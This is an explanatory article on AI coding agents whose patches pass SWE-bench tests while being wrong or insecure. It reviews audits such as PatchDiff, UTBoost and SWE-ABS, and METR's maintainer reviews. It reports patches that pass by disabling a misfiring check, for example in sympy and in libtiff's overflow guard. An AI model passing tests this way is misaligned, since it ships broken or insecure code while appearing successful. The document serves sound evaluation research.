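# AI-generated code that passes its tests but is wrong or insecure

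## What does passing its tests show about a piece of code?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write code as well as prose. Programmers often give whole tasks to a coding agent, a language model that reads a code repository (the files that make up a software project), edits files and runs commands over many steps. The software that gives the model its tools, instructions and limits is called a harness. Claude Code, Codex and SWE-agent are harnesses.

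People mostly judge the quality of AI-generated code by tests, small programs that run the code and check the result. Tests take little effort to run and don't require an expert to read the code, so researchers use them to score models on benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks for comparing models. Developers also use tests as verifiers, which are automatic procedures for accepting, ranking or rewarding a model's output. Passing is evidence of quality, but code can pass all its tests and still be wrong or insecure, which are separate faults.

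### A function with two faults

The short Python function below is meant to return the last few lines of a log, a file where a program records what it has done.

```python
def last_lines(name, n):
    """Return the last n lines of the log file called name."""
    with open("logs/" + name) as f:
        return f.read().splitlines()[-n:]
```

Suppose that the file `app.log` holds three lines, "start", "ready" and "stop". A programmer writes three tests, each of which calls the function and states the answer it should give:

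```python
assert last_lines("app.log", 1) == ["stop"]
assert last_lines("app.log", 2) == ["ready", "stop"]
assert last_lines("app.log", 5) == ["start", "ready", "stop"]
```

The function passes all three tests. But when n = 0, it returns the whole file instead of an empty list, because -0 is just 0 in Python and a slice that starts at position 0 includes everything. The function is therefore wrong on an input that its description allows.

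The other fault is that the function doesn't check file names. Suppose a website lets visitors choose which log to view, and a visitor types `../settings/passwords.txt`. The two dots mean "go up one folder", so the function leaves the logs folder and returns the last lines of the password file. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of security flaw, lists this one as CWE-22, path traversal. Each fault needs its own fix, so a special case for n = 0 would not prevent this attack. In a narrow sense the function does its job during the attack, since it returns the last lines of the file the visitor named. More tests on ordinary log files would miss this flaw, however many were added.

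The three tests above are functional tests, which check that a feature does what somebody asked for. A security test checks that a particular attack fails. Here it would call the function with a name that begins with two dots and check that the function rejects that name.

Every test also needs a way to decide the right outcome for a given input, which researchers call the test oracle. In the example, the programmer supplied the answers by hand. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists other oracles, including a reference program whose output counts as right and a human reviewer's judgement. An oracle can be mistaken, or stricter than the task, so tests can err in two ways. They can pass code that is wrong (false acceptance), as happened with `last_lines`, or fail code that is right (false rejection). Suppose the programmer adds a fourth test,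 which expects the error message "n must be at least 1" when n is 0. A corrected function that returns an empty list would fail it, although the description doesn't mention an error. Adding tests can therefore catch faults that the old ones missed but also, as Wu and colleagues point out, reject valid alternatives.

### What a finite set of tests can establish

A function is correct if its output is acceptable for every input its description allows. Passing a test suite shows only that its outputs match the expected answers for the inputs tested. A function is secure if nothing forbidden happens on any input an attacker can send. These inputs are a different and usually larger set than the permitted ones, and they include strings that no honest user would type.

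One failed test with a sound oracle shows that the code is wrong. Passed tests prove it correct only if they cover every input in P, and nobody can try every file name with every number. Passed tests are still evidence about untested inputs, because programs tend to treat similar inputs alike. For example, a function that handles n = 1 and n = 2 will very likely handle n = 3. This inference is less reliable at boundaries such as zero, where code may take a different path. It is even less reliable for security, because an attacker looks for the input that breaks the pattern instead of choosing inputs at random.

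According to Wu and colleagues, whether code that passes its tests also meets the requirement depends on three things: the behaviours that the suite covers, the validity of its expected outcomes, and the environment in which the tests run. Programmers often measure the first by coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. This measure is limited because a test can run a line without checking the behaviour that matters. The three tests of `last_lines` have 100% line coverage.

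### The problem before language models

Researchers encountered false acceptance on a large scale in automated program repair, which tries to fix bugs without a human programmer. GenProg, one of the best-known repair systems, uses no language model. It starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It then deletes pieces of code, or copies pieces from elsewhere in the same program, until some version passes every test. GenProg's developers reported that it found patches, or sets of code changes, for 55 of 105 defects in large C programs.

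Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found correct ones for 2 of the 105 defects. Part of the gap came from faulty test scripts. For 37 of the 55 defects, no reported patch gave the right output even on the inputs in the test suite. In libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without an error code, not that its output was correct. For the programming language PHP, the test script was itself written in PHP, and GenProg's setup ran it on the patched copy of PHP, so a patch could break the script that was testing it.

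That left 18 defects for which some patch really passed the tests, and for 16 of them every passing patch was wrong. The 18 defects had 110 passing patches in total, and 104 of these amounted to deleting functionality. In a typical case, a safety check fires when it should not. One test exposes this, but no test covers the cases where the check should fire, so a patch that removes the check passes every test. For one libtiff defect, a passing patch removed a check against integer overflow, where a number grows too large for its storage. This reopened a security hole from an earlier version that let a remote attacker run their own code.

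Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. They also repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and reran GenProg. After two rounds, it produced no patches at all. They argue that a thin test suite may be enough for human developers, who know what a feature is for and want to keep it, but a blind search has only the tests to guide it. Language models don't search blindly, and Wu and colleagues caution that the ratios from these older tools are specific to those tools. But a fixed test suite leaves some behavior untested, so a wrong patch can pass regardless of which tool wrote it.

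In the same year Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured such gaps by using two independent test suites on 998 buggy versions of six small programs from an introductory C course. The course instructor wrote one suite from the text of the assignments. The researchers generated most of the other with KLEE, a tool that analyses a program (here the instructor's own solution) and finds inputs that reach its different branches. GenProg and a related tool, TrpAutoRepair, repaired the programs using only the instructor's suite, and the researchers then tested the repairs on the second suite. Every patch passed all of the first suite, but the median patch passed 75% of the second. Researchers call this overfitting: the patch fits the tests used to build it better than it fits the task. Patches overfitted less when the tools used fuller suites. The programs were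 tiny (the instructor's versions ran from 13 to 24 lines), so the 75% is a poor guide to large software. Overfitting isn't limited to automated repair, though, because the students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, even though they saw only how many tests passed, and neither tool did significantly better than they did.

The first benchmarks for language models had the same weakness. HumanEval, released in 2021, consists mostly of self-contained problems that a few lines of code can solve, each with some tests. In 2023, a project called EvalPlus generated many more tests for the same problems. Models' scores fell because some answers that had passed the original tests failed the new ones.

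### How SWE-bench judges a patch

Later in 2023, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues published *SWE-bench*, a benchmark that takes its tasks and tests from the history of real open-source projects on GitHub, a website that hosts code. A GitHub user who finds a bug or wants a feature can open an issue. Someone may answer with a pull request, which is a proposed patch, and the project's maintainers may merge it into the code. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests with and without the rest of each pull request, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

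The model receives the text of the issue, about 195 words on average, and a snapshot of the repository as it stood before the pull request, on average 438,000 lines of code. It does not receive the tests or the reference patch, which is the human-written change that the maintainers merged (papers also call it the gold or oracle patch). The model must return its own patch, which is graded as follows.

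1. The grading software restores the snapshot and installs the project in a clean environment. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, this is now a Docker container, a sealed-off environment that is the same on every machine.
2. It adds the test changes from the original pull request.
3. It applies the model's patch. If the patch does not fit the code, even after an automatic attempt to repair its formatting, the score is zero.
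4. It runs every test in the test files that the pull request changed.
5. It compares the outcomes with two lists, which the researchers made in advance by running the same tests before and after the reference patch. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the reference patch and pass after it, and they check that the issue is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after, and they check that nothing else has broken.

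Every test on both lists must pass, and a missing result counts as a failure. A partial fix therefore scores the same as no patch, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out. When all the tests pass, SWE-bench counts the task as "resolved", which the guide defines only as the patch having made the required tests pass. "Test-passing patch" is a more exact name, because the patch may or may not be correct. Researchers call it a "plausible patch".

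It makes sense to run tests rather than simply compare the model's patch with the reference patch, because programmers can fix the same bug in different ways. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 correct patches in which 45 differed from the developers' own. But the tests on the two lists are a small sample. In 60% of the tasks, there is only one fail-to-pass test for the whole issue, though it may contain several checks. And a fail-to-pass test has been shown only to distinguish the buggy program from the reference version. Nobody knows whether it can also distinguish the reference version from a program that is wrong in a new way until somebody writes that program.

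### The Verified subset

In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that became the most widely cited version of the benchmark. OpenAI was mainly concerned about tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. In the issue, someone reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting and asks whether this is intended. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers settled on in a discussion the model cannot see, so a sensible fix would almost certainly fail.

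OpenAI hired 93 software developers to find such cases. Three of them reviewed each of 1,699 tasks and graded, from 0 to 3, how vague the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed a task if any of its three reviewers gave it a 2 or 3 on either measure. The reviewers flagged 61.1% of tasks for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague issues, and the screening removed 68.3% in all. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's current model, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new subset with the best harness OpenAI tried.

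Reviewers could also report tests that were too easy to pass, but the grading scale did not measure this. In one of OpenAI's examples of a good task, a function in sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the pull request adds a check that this expression now works. Every correct solution would pass this check, and the reviewer gave it the best grade. But the check tests only one input, so on its own it would not catch a patch that handles this expression and mishandles others.

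The tasks are mostly small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that around 90% of them would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and that nearly half of all the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. Scores also depend on the setup. The research institute Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not work reliably on its machines (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). Its staff delete the later history of each repository, where a model could find the human solution, and instruct the model not to edit the tests. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", and OpenAI has stopped using it, for reasons given in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

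SWE-bench Verified kept the original grading rule, which runs only the test files that the pull request changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) identifies this as a flaw. Those files are the most likely to bear on the issue, but a patch can also break behaviour that the project tests in other files, and the grading software never runs those tests.

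In other cases, the grading lacks a necessary test altogether. Wang and colleagues describe another issue from sympy, which does not allow points with imaginary coordinates. When sympy was set to leave expressions unevaluated, the function that extracts the imaginary part of a number always returned something that Python treats as true, so sympy rejected even the point (1, 2). The reference patch correctly checks whether the imaginary part is zero, while the patch from CodeStory, a coding agent, switches the check off in that mode. Both patches fix the reported crash and pass the tests, but with CodeStory's patch, sympy also accepts a point that does have an imaginary coordinate. GenProg repaired libtiff in much the same way, by disabling a check that misfired. Wang and colleagues estimate that wrong patches of all kinds add about six percentage points to the scores of the three tools they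 studied.

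## How many patches that pass the tests are wrong?

About 2% to 20% of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified are wrong, according to estimates from three audits in which researchers retested passing patches written by coding agents. The estimates differ mainly because some audits searched harder for errors than others and because they used different rules for calling a patch wrong.

Reviewers can find errors that the original tests missed by reading the code, but this is slow. To judge CodeStory's patch for sympy, Wang and colleagues had to look up how two other functions worked, and a reviewer would have to start again with the next agent's patch. Once a test exposes the error, reviewers can run it on every later patch for the same issue. All three teams therefore had language models write new tests, and mainly used the behavior of the program with the reference patch to decide which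 results were correct.

### Differential testing and mutation testing

Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same input and compares the results. In these audits, one version contains the reference patch and the other contains the agent's patch. The reference version's output serves as the right answer, so nobody has to work it out in advance. For example, suppose the reference version of `last_lines`, the function from the previous section, returns an empty list when n is 0. The faulty version returns the same results as the reference for n = 1 and n = 2, but at n = 0 it returns the whole file.

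A difference in behaviour doesn't prove that the agent's patch is wrong. When n is -1, the faulty function returns everything except the first line, while a reference version might raise an error. The description doesn't cover negative numbers, so either result could be acceptable. Wu and colleagues describe a study of older Java repairs in which generated tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that people had labelled correct. Ten of the 16 turned out to be wrong, and the other six were false alarms.

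Mutation testing measures how well a test suite catches faults. A researcher plants a fault in a correct program, creating a "mutant", and runs the tests. If they all pass, the suite has a gap. For example, deleting the special case for n = 0 from a corrected `last_lines` creates a mutant that passes all three original tests, so the suite needs a fourth.

Traditional tools make mutants by mechanical edits, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. Language models can write faults that are harder to catch. In *SWE-Mutation* (2026), which measures how well language models write test suites, the average detection rate was 71% for conventional mutants and 40% for mutants written by an agent.

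### PatchDiff

Wang and colleagues audited all 877 passing patches from three tools on SWE-bench Verified: 311 from CodeStory, 301 from LearnByInteract and 265 from OpenHands. They first ran all of the project's test files, including those that SWE-bench leaves out, and marked a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the reference patch passed. To rule out flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others, they ran the deciding tests 20 times with the reference patch. They also ignored failures that were only about coding style, such as spaces at the end of a line.

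Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed. One was CodeStory's patch for a Django issue about session data, the information a website keeps about a visitor between pages. The patch was meant to make Django write this data in an older format under a certain setting. It did, but Django's existing function for reading the old format could not handle the output. A test of that function caught the problem, but the test was in a file that the pull request had not touched.

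This 7.8% is the most reliable figure in the three audits, because the projects' own developers wrote the tests and no language model helped judge the patches. SWE-bench could easily fix the flaw by running all the functional tests, which would lower the three tools' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average.

For errors that no existing test catches, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which uses differential testing. It works through each patch as follows.

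1. It skips the patch if the code is identical to the reference patch, apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests and records which functions call which. From these records it picks functions that the developers' tests call directly and that contain the changed code or lead to it. Developers usually have definite expectations of such functions. PatchDiff keeps at most ten, preferring those closest to the change.
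3. For each function, it gives a language model (GPT-4o mini) both patches, the relevant code and examples of how the tests reach the changed part. It asks the model to reason about how the patches differ, and then to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It requests ten attempts.
4. If an attempt doesn't separate the patches and some of its tests fail with both, the model gets the results and tries to repair the tests so that they pass with the reference patch. It has two rounds to do this.
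5. PatchDiff discards tests that stray to other functions. It runs the rest 20 times with each patch, and keeps a test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

For the sympy issue about imaginary coordinates, PatchDiff produced a test that tries to create the point (i, 1), where i is the imaginary unit, with sympy set to leave expressions unevaluated. Sympy raises the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" with the reference patch, but creates the point with CodeStory's patch, which had switched off the check. The benchmark's maintainers could add this test to the suite to catch any later patch that makes the same mistake.

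PatchDiff found a difference from the reference patch in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Of these, 215 had passed the full developer suite, so PatchDiff and the suite mostly catch different patches. Wang and colleagues also tried two existing test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on the 133 patches with compatible Python versions. Neither found any differences, while PatchDiff found differences in 56 of these patches. But this is weak evidence about the quality of the generators' tests, because Pynguin produced tests for only 3 of the patches and CoverUp for only 40.

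### From 260 differences to an estimate of 11%

Wang and colleagues then read a sample of 77 of the 260 patches. One researcher compared each patch with the issue, the reference patch and the test results, and discussed doubtful cases with a second. They judged 22 patches wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51.

Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the issue but broke something else, as in the sympy example. Six were partial fixes. In scikit-learn, for instance, a clustering function crashed when one of its settings was a fraction between 0 and 1, and LearnByInteract's patch replaced the crash with a different error for some of these fractions. Three patches made needless changes that did harm, such as a repeated line that put every item into a list twice. The remaining two contained plain coding errors. One tried to catch an error type that the program never defined, which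 went unnoticed because no test reached that line.

In 36 of the 77 sampled cases where the agent's patch diverged from the reference patch, both changed the same behaviour but implemented the change differently. In 21, the agent changed something that the reference patch did not, and in only 4 it left out a change that the reference patch made. In the other 16, the two patches had no change in common. GenProg's wrong patches mostly deleted functionality, whereas the newer tools more often made extra changes, which account for 8 of the 22 wrong patches.

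Two of the four correct patches differed from the reference patch only because the reference patch contained changes unrelated to the issue. For the other two, PatchDiff's test used an input that the program was never supposed to accept.

Most of the 51 undecided cases depend on details that the issue does not specify. In one issue, matplotlib, a charting library, crashed when a user tried to save a figure object to a file. CodeStory's patch removes the figure's canvas, the object it draws on, before saving and does not restore it when the user loads the figure. With the reference patch, the canvas is still available after loading. Both patches stop the crash, and the issue doesn't specify either behaviour. A project's maintainers can better judge such details, and METR (2026) has studied whether they would merge patches that pass SWE-bench.

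The estimate of 11% comes from these counts in three steps.

- If the sample is typical, 22/77 of the 260 differing patches are wrong, which is about 74.
- The full developer suite caught 68 wrong patches, of which PatchDiff had flagged 45. Adding the other 23 gives about 97.
- 97 out of 877 is 11%.

The three tools each attempted 500 tasks, so 97 wrong patches out of 1,500 attempts would add about 6.5 percentage points to their average score. Wang and colleagues give 6.4 points in the body of their paper, but 6.2 in its abstract and in the abstract in the programme of ICSE 2026, a software engineering conference. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion, but 6.4 is closer to the figure calculated from the counts.

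How the undecided cases are counted matters far more. The 11% comes from counting them all as right. If they were all wrong, the share in the sample would be 73 out of 77, and the same steps would give about 270 wrong patches, or 31%. The three tools' average score would then fall from 58.5% to about 40%, instead of about 52%. Neither extreme is likely, since some unspecified details are harmless and others would annoy users, but the data cannot narrow the range further.

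Sampling error has a smaller effect. Wang and colleagues put the sample's margin of error at about 9 points either way, which would put the 11% between 8% and 14%. The low end of that range is too low, because 79 patches, or 9%, are known to be wrong without any extrapolation. Of these, 68 failed the developers' tests and 11 were exposed only by manual reading.

The estimate also assumes that the remaining 594 patches, in which neither check found a problem, are correct. Some are probably wrong in ways that GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model even at the time, did not test for, so this assumption probably lowers the estimate. Human judgement is another source of error, because people often disagree about patches. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches. Five developers judged each patch independently, and all five agreed on only 118 of them.

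### UTBoost

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covered many more agents but found errors in a much smaller share of their patches. It examined the passing patches of 45 agents on the Verified leaderboard as of December 2024, and those of 44 agents on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 fairly self-contained bug fixes that overlaps with Verified.

Their test generator gives GPT-4o the issue, the original tests and an outline of the project. The model chooses where a new test belongs, narrowing from files to functions to lines, and then writes the test. The researchers drew 61 samples per task, most of them with the model's randomness set high to vary the tests. They ran the new tests on the reference patch and on each agent's patch. Where the results differed, two of the researchers read the tests and patches and agreed on whether the original suite had tested too little.

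One gap was in the tests for seaborn, another charting library. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data in its two inputs, x and y. The original test has values missing from both. A patch from an IBM agent removes the missing values from x and y separately and raises an error if the two lists then differ in length. It passes the original test but fails when only x has missing values, which is common in real data.

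The researchers found such gaps in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks and 23 of the 300 Lite tasks. Agents had produced 584 passing patches for the 26 Verified tasks, and the new tests rejected 92 of them, or 15.7%. In Lite they rejected 170 of 599, or 28.4%. Both percentages cover only tasks that were selected because the new tests had exposed a weakness in their original tests. The leaderboard scores add up to about 7,500 passing patches for Verified as a whole, and the 92 rejected patches are just over 1% of that total.

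UTBoost also found a fault in how SWE-bench reads test results. SWE-bench uses a small program called a parser to extract each test's name and result from the log that a project prints when it runs its tests. Some Django tests print a description on a second line, and the parser mistook the description for the name. It recorded one test as "Regression for #9362", and in a single task it misread 55 tests. SWE-bench had also used the parser to make its lists of required tests, so those lists were wrong, and a patch could break a test missing from them without being marked wrong for it.

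Yu and colleagues repaired the parser and found errors in the lists for 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. Most of these errors didn't affect the verdicts, but the repair exposed 79 wrong patches in Verified and 64 in Lite. Including those caught by the new tests, and counting patches caught both ways only once, the totals are 169 in Verified and 176 in Lite, or about 2% and 5% of all passing patches. Part of the difference may be because Lite tasks didn't have to pass OpenAI's human screening, although that screening mainly concerned tests that are too strict.

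These low rates are weak evidence that the remaining patches are right. The generator received neither the agent's patch nor the reference patch, so it had to guess from the issue and the existing tests where an error might be. PatchDiff could compare the two patches and target their differences.

### SWE-ABS

The highest figure comes from *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. Two of the researchers, Boxi Yu and Pinjia He, had also worked on UTBoost. The team collected patches from the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025, and 11,041 of these patches had passed. They used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests in two stages.

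In the first stage, the model writes new tests using the issue, the reference patch and the original tests. Because it has seen the reference patch, it can easily write a test that only that patch can pass, for instance by requiring the exact wording of its error message. The model therefore reviews its tests for such details and rewrites them to be more general. Program slicing, an analysis, then finds the lines that influence the changed code or depend on it, and the model writes tests for any of these lines that no test runs yet.

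The second stage uses mutation testing. The model alters the reference patch to make it subtly wrong while still passing the original tests. Because language models can misjudge their own mutants, three models vote on whether each one concerns the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference. If a wrong mutant passes the strengthened tests, they are still too weak, and the model adds a test to catch it. If a mutant that is equivalent to the reference fails, the tests are too strict, and the model loosens them. Both corrections depend on the votes being right.

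One example is a task from Django, which can start the command-line client of the PostgreSQL database for the user. The task was to rewrite this code so that Django passes the password to the client in an environment variable, a named setting that one program passes to another and whose value must be a string. The reference patch converts the password to a string first, but 25 of the agents' patches don't. The original test runs the relevant line but doesn't expose the omission, because its password, "secret", is already a string. All 25 patches fail a new test that uses a non-string password, such as a whole number.

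The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%), including at least one patch in 251 of the 500 tasks. TRAE with ByteDance's model Doubao-Seed-Code fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and from first place to fifth. The average drop was 14.6 percentage points.

All 30 agents changed rank, but even small corrections can reorder agents whose scores are close. The top five had been within 2.4 points of each other, a gap of 12 tasks. Live-SWE-agent rose from second place to first because it lost 12 points while TRAE lost 16.6. UTBoost's tests lowered the same 30 agents' scores by only 0.7 points on average, and 24 of them still changed rank. A lead of a few points on the original tests is therefore poor evidence that one agent is better than another.

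Yu and colleagues also measured what each part of the method contributes. The first batch of tests, before the coverage step, caught patches in 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that nothing had run raised this to 198, and adding the mutants raised it to 251. Most of the gain therefore came from having a strong model with access to the reference patch write more tests. Coverage added little, as the `last_lines` example would suggest, since three tests there run every line and miss both faults. The choice of model seems to matter somewhat. In a comparison on 50 tasks, GPT-5 and the open model GLM-4.7 each strengthened 31, but scores dropped by an average of 19.4 points with GPT-5 and 15.9 with GLM-4.7.

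Two of the researchers read 100 of the rejected patches to classify the errors that the new tests catch. They found that 47 had logic errors, where the code does the wrong thing in situations that the original tests don't cover. Another 35 were incomplete fixes, which handle the main case but miss others. The rest had smaller mistakes, such as confusing numbers with strings or mishandling values at the edge of a permitted range. The exact shares are uncertain. The ICML slides by Yu and colleagues give 46% logic errors and 29% incomplete fixes, and report an agreement between reviewers of 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But in both versions, logic errors and incomplete fixes make up at least three quarters of the total.

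### Tests that were too strict

Despite the safeguards, some of the new tests required incidental details found only in the reference patch. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found such tests in 53 of them. They loosened or removed those checks before calculating the results, so the 2,184 rejections come from the corrected tests. They describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues point out that this figure is a share of tasks and doesn't measure how many correct patches the tests reject.

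Leaving out the 53 tasks altogether is a more useful check. This removes 501 rejections and leaves 1,683, about 15% of the original 11,041 patches, so the high figure doesn't depend on the tasks where the researchers knew of a problem. But those tasks account for nearly a quarter of all rejections even after correction, and the tests for 45 of them still reject about 11 patches per task, compared with about 8 for the other strengthened tasks. Vague issues may lead agents into more errors, and some of the corrected tests may still be too strict.

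One questionable test can skew the results a lot, because up to 30 agents attempted the same task. The password test alone accounts for 25 rejections, and it is debatable whether those patches are wrong. As Yu and colleagues summarise it, the issue asks for a different way of passing on the password and doesn't mention passwords that aren't strings. But a user who wrote a numeric password in the settings would get an error, so the omission is arguably a bug. Wang and colleagues might well have classed it as "uncertain".

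The two teams' manual reviews suggest that this difference in standards is large. Wang and colleagues could not reach a verdict on two thirds of the patches they read. SWE-ABS assigned an error type to all 100 rejected patches, and its published breakdown has no category for patches that were right or impossible to judge. Part of the contrast is justified, because the SWE-ABS tests had already gone through several rounds of loosening and PatchDiff's had not. But that is unlikely to explain a drop in undecided cases from two thirds to none. The 19.8% is best read as the share of patches that fail a stricter set of tests, and most of those patches are probably wrong.

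### A harder benchmark with the same weakness

Yu and colleagues repeated the exercise on SWE-bench Pro to see whether weak tests were peculiar to SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are old and mostly small. SWE-bench Pro is a later benchmark with tasks in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. Its reference patches average 107 lines across four files, and the best agent in the study solved 45.9% of the tasks. Yu and colleagues randomly chose 150 tasks that at least one agent had passed, and tested the patches of 13 agents.

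The results on the Pro sample were similar. The new tests rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests in 97 of the 150 tasks (65%), and scores fell by 16.5 points on average. The 65% is not quite comparable with the 50% for Verified, because a task can count as strengthened only if some agent has passed it, and the Pro sample consists entirely of such tasks. It is safer to conclude that a harder benchmark does not necessarily have better tests. Both benchmarks take most of their tests from pull requests, where a developer wrote them to check one particular patch.

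### Why the rates differ

The table below sets the main figures for SWE-bench Verified side by side.

| Audit | Passing patches examined | Counted as wrong | Share | Basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, developer tests | 877 | 68 | 7.8% | The project's own tests |
| Wang and colleagues, PatchDiff estimate | 877 | about 97 | 11% | Manual reading of a sample, undecided cases counted as right |
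| The same, undecided cases counted as wrong | 877 | about 270 | 31% | Manual reading of a sample |
| Yu and colleagues, UTBoost, 26 weak tasks | 584 | 92 | 15.7% | New tests, checked by hand |
| Yu and colleagues, UTBoost, all tasks | about 7,500 | 169 | 2% | New tests and a repaired parser |
| Yu and colleagues, SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 2,184 | 19.8% | New tests, corrected in 53 tasks |

The two UTBoost rows come from the same audit and differ only because they use different denominators. The 2% is the relevant figure for how often a passing patch is wrong, but it is only a minimum.

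The difference between UTBoost's and SWE-ABS's results comes from their tests. When Yu and colleagues compared the two on the same 11,041 patches, UTBoost's tests rejected 105, about 1%, while SWE-ABS's rejected 2,184. SWE-ABS used a stronger model, which worked from the reference patch and from mutants, and found gaps in ten times as many tasks as UTBoost had. In older research, too, the number of wrong patches caught depended on how the tests were generated. Wu and colleagues describe 381 patches that earlier researchers had labelled wrong, of which one combination of test generators caught 274 and another generator caught 143. A low rate can therefore mean either that few patches are wrong or that the audit missed many that are.

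PatchDiff and SWE-ABS both compare patches with the reference and look hard for differences, so the rule for doubtful cases matters more when comparing their results. PatchDiff found a difference in 29.6% of patches, but Wang and colleagues counted only clear errors, which gave 11%. SWE-ABS removed tests that seemed unfair and counted every remaining failure, which gave 19.8%. This is well within the range of 11% to 31% that PatchDiff's data allow, so the two audits are compatible. Their patches come from different agents, which may add to the difference, but neither audit can isolate that effect.

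Together, the audits suggest that at least one in ten passing patches on SWE-bench Verified was clearly wrong. The share is closer to one in five if patches must also handle reasonable inputs that the issue doesn't mention. It could be much higher only if most of the undecided cases were wrong.

Subtracting these shares from a benchmark score does not give an agent's true success rate. All three audits began with patches that had passed, so they could find wrong patches that passed but not correct patches that failed. OpenAI's audits of the benchmark found that some correct patches fail the original tests, and counting those patches would raise the scores. Wrong patches that pass can also introduce errors into later research. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark for the tests that agents write, labels each of its 82,579 patches correct or incorrect by whether it passes the official tests, so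 it labels a wrong patch as correct if the patch passes.

### Newer models

The newest patches in the three audits date from December 2025. Wu and colleagues review audits of coding agents, but none covers models from late 2026, so nobody can say with much confidence whether the share of wrong patches has fallen since December 2025.

Earlier data give slight evidence that better agents do not make far fewer hidden errors. UTBoost's added tests rejected 1.2% of the passing patches on the leaderboard of December 2024, and 1.0% of those from the top 30 agents a year later. The best score rose from 55% in the first sample to 78.8% in the second. But the added tests cover only a few tasks, and the later agents also passed harder tasks on which nobody had tried earlier patches. Yu and colleagues have published the SWE-ABS tests for all 500 tasks, so the developer of a newer model could get much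 better evidence by running them on the model's patches.

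## Would a project's maintainers accept code that passes?

Maintainers would reject many of the patches that pass. In a study published in March 2026 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, maintainers reviewed AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified and accepted roughly a third to a half of them. But they also rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had already merged, so a rejection is weaker evidence of a fault than it may seem.

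Code is unacceptable to a project if the maintainers won't add it, even if it is correct. If someone fixed both faults in `last_lines`, a maintainer might still reject the new version because the project already has a function that reads the end of a file, or because the author also rewrote ten unrelated functions. Maintainers also accept incorrect code. Most of the bugs people report on GitHub are in code that a maintainer merged.

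Audits like those in the previous section add tests to find incorrect code. Maintainers consider more than correctness, so their reasons for accepting or rejecting code matter as much as their decisions.

### How METR ran the reviews

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The patches came from runs that Epoch AI had made with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the original version), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

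METR's researchers uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project on GitHub, where the maintainers reviewed it like any other pull request. The researchers included 47 human patches among the AI ones, which were the reference patches for a random half of the tasks. They did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. For each patch, a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

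A maintainer could see the same issue several times, with patches from different models. METR therefore sent the patches in waves, with each issue appearing at most once per wave, and found no sign that the maintainers became harsher or more lenient in later waves.

The reviews differed from normal ones in two main ways. First, maintainers did not have the usual continuous integration, a system that automatically runs tests and style checks on every pull request, because METR could not keep it running on such old versions of the code. METR instead told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. The second difference favoured the AI patches. METR asked maintainers not to hold missing tests against a patch, because the agents had no instructions to write proper ones.

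### The correction for reviewer noise

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although all had passed the tests and the projects had already merged them. Many of the rejections must have been over small things, since the maintainers rated these patches as 90% of the way to mergeable on average. METR takes this as a sign that the last step of a review is partly a matter of taste.

To correct for this, METR divides every acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, the model's corrected score is 50%. The idea is that reviewers who reject about a third of the good human patches will probably reject the same share of equally good AI patches. METR doesn't adjust the test scores, because all the human patches pass the tests.

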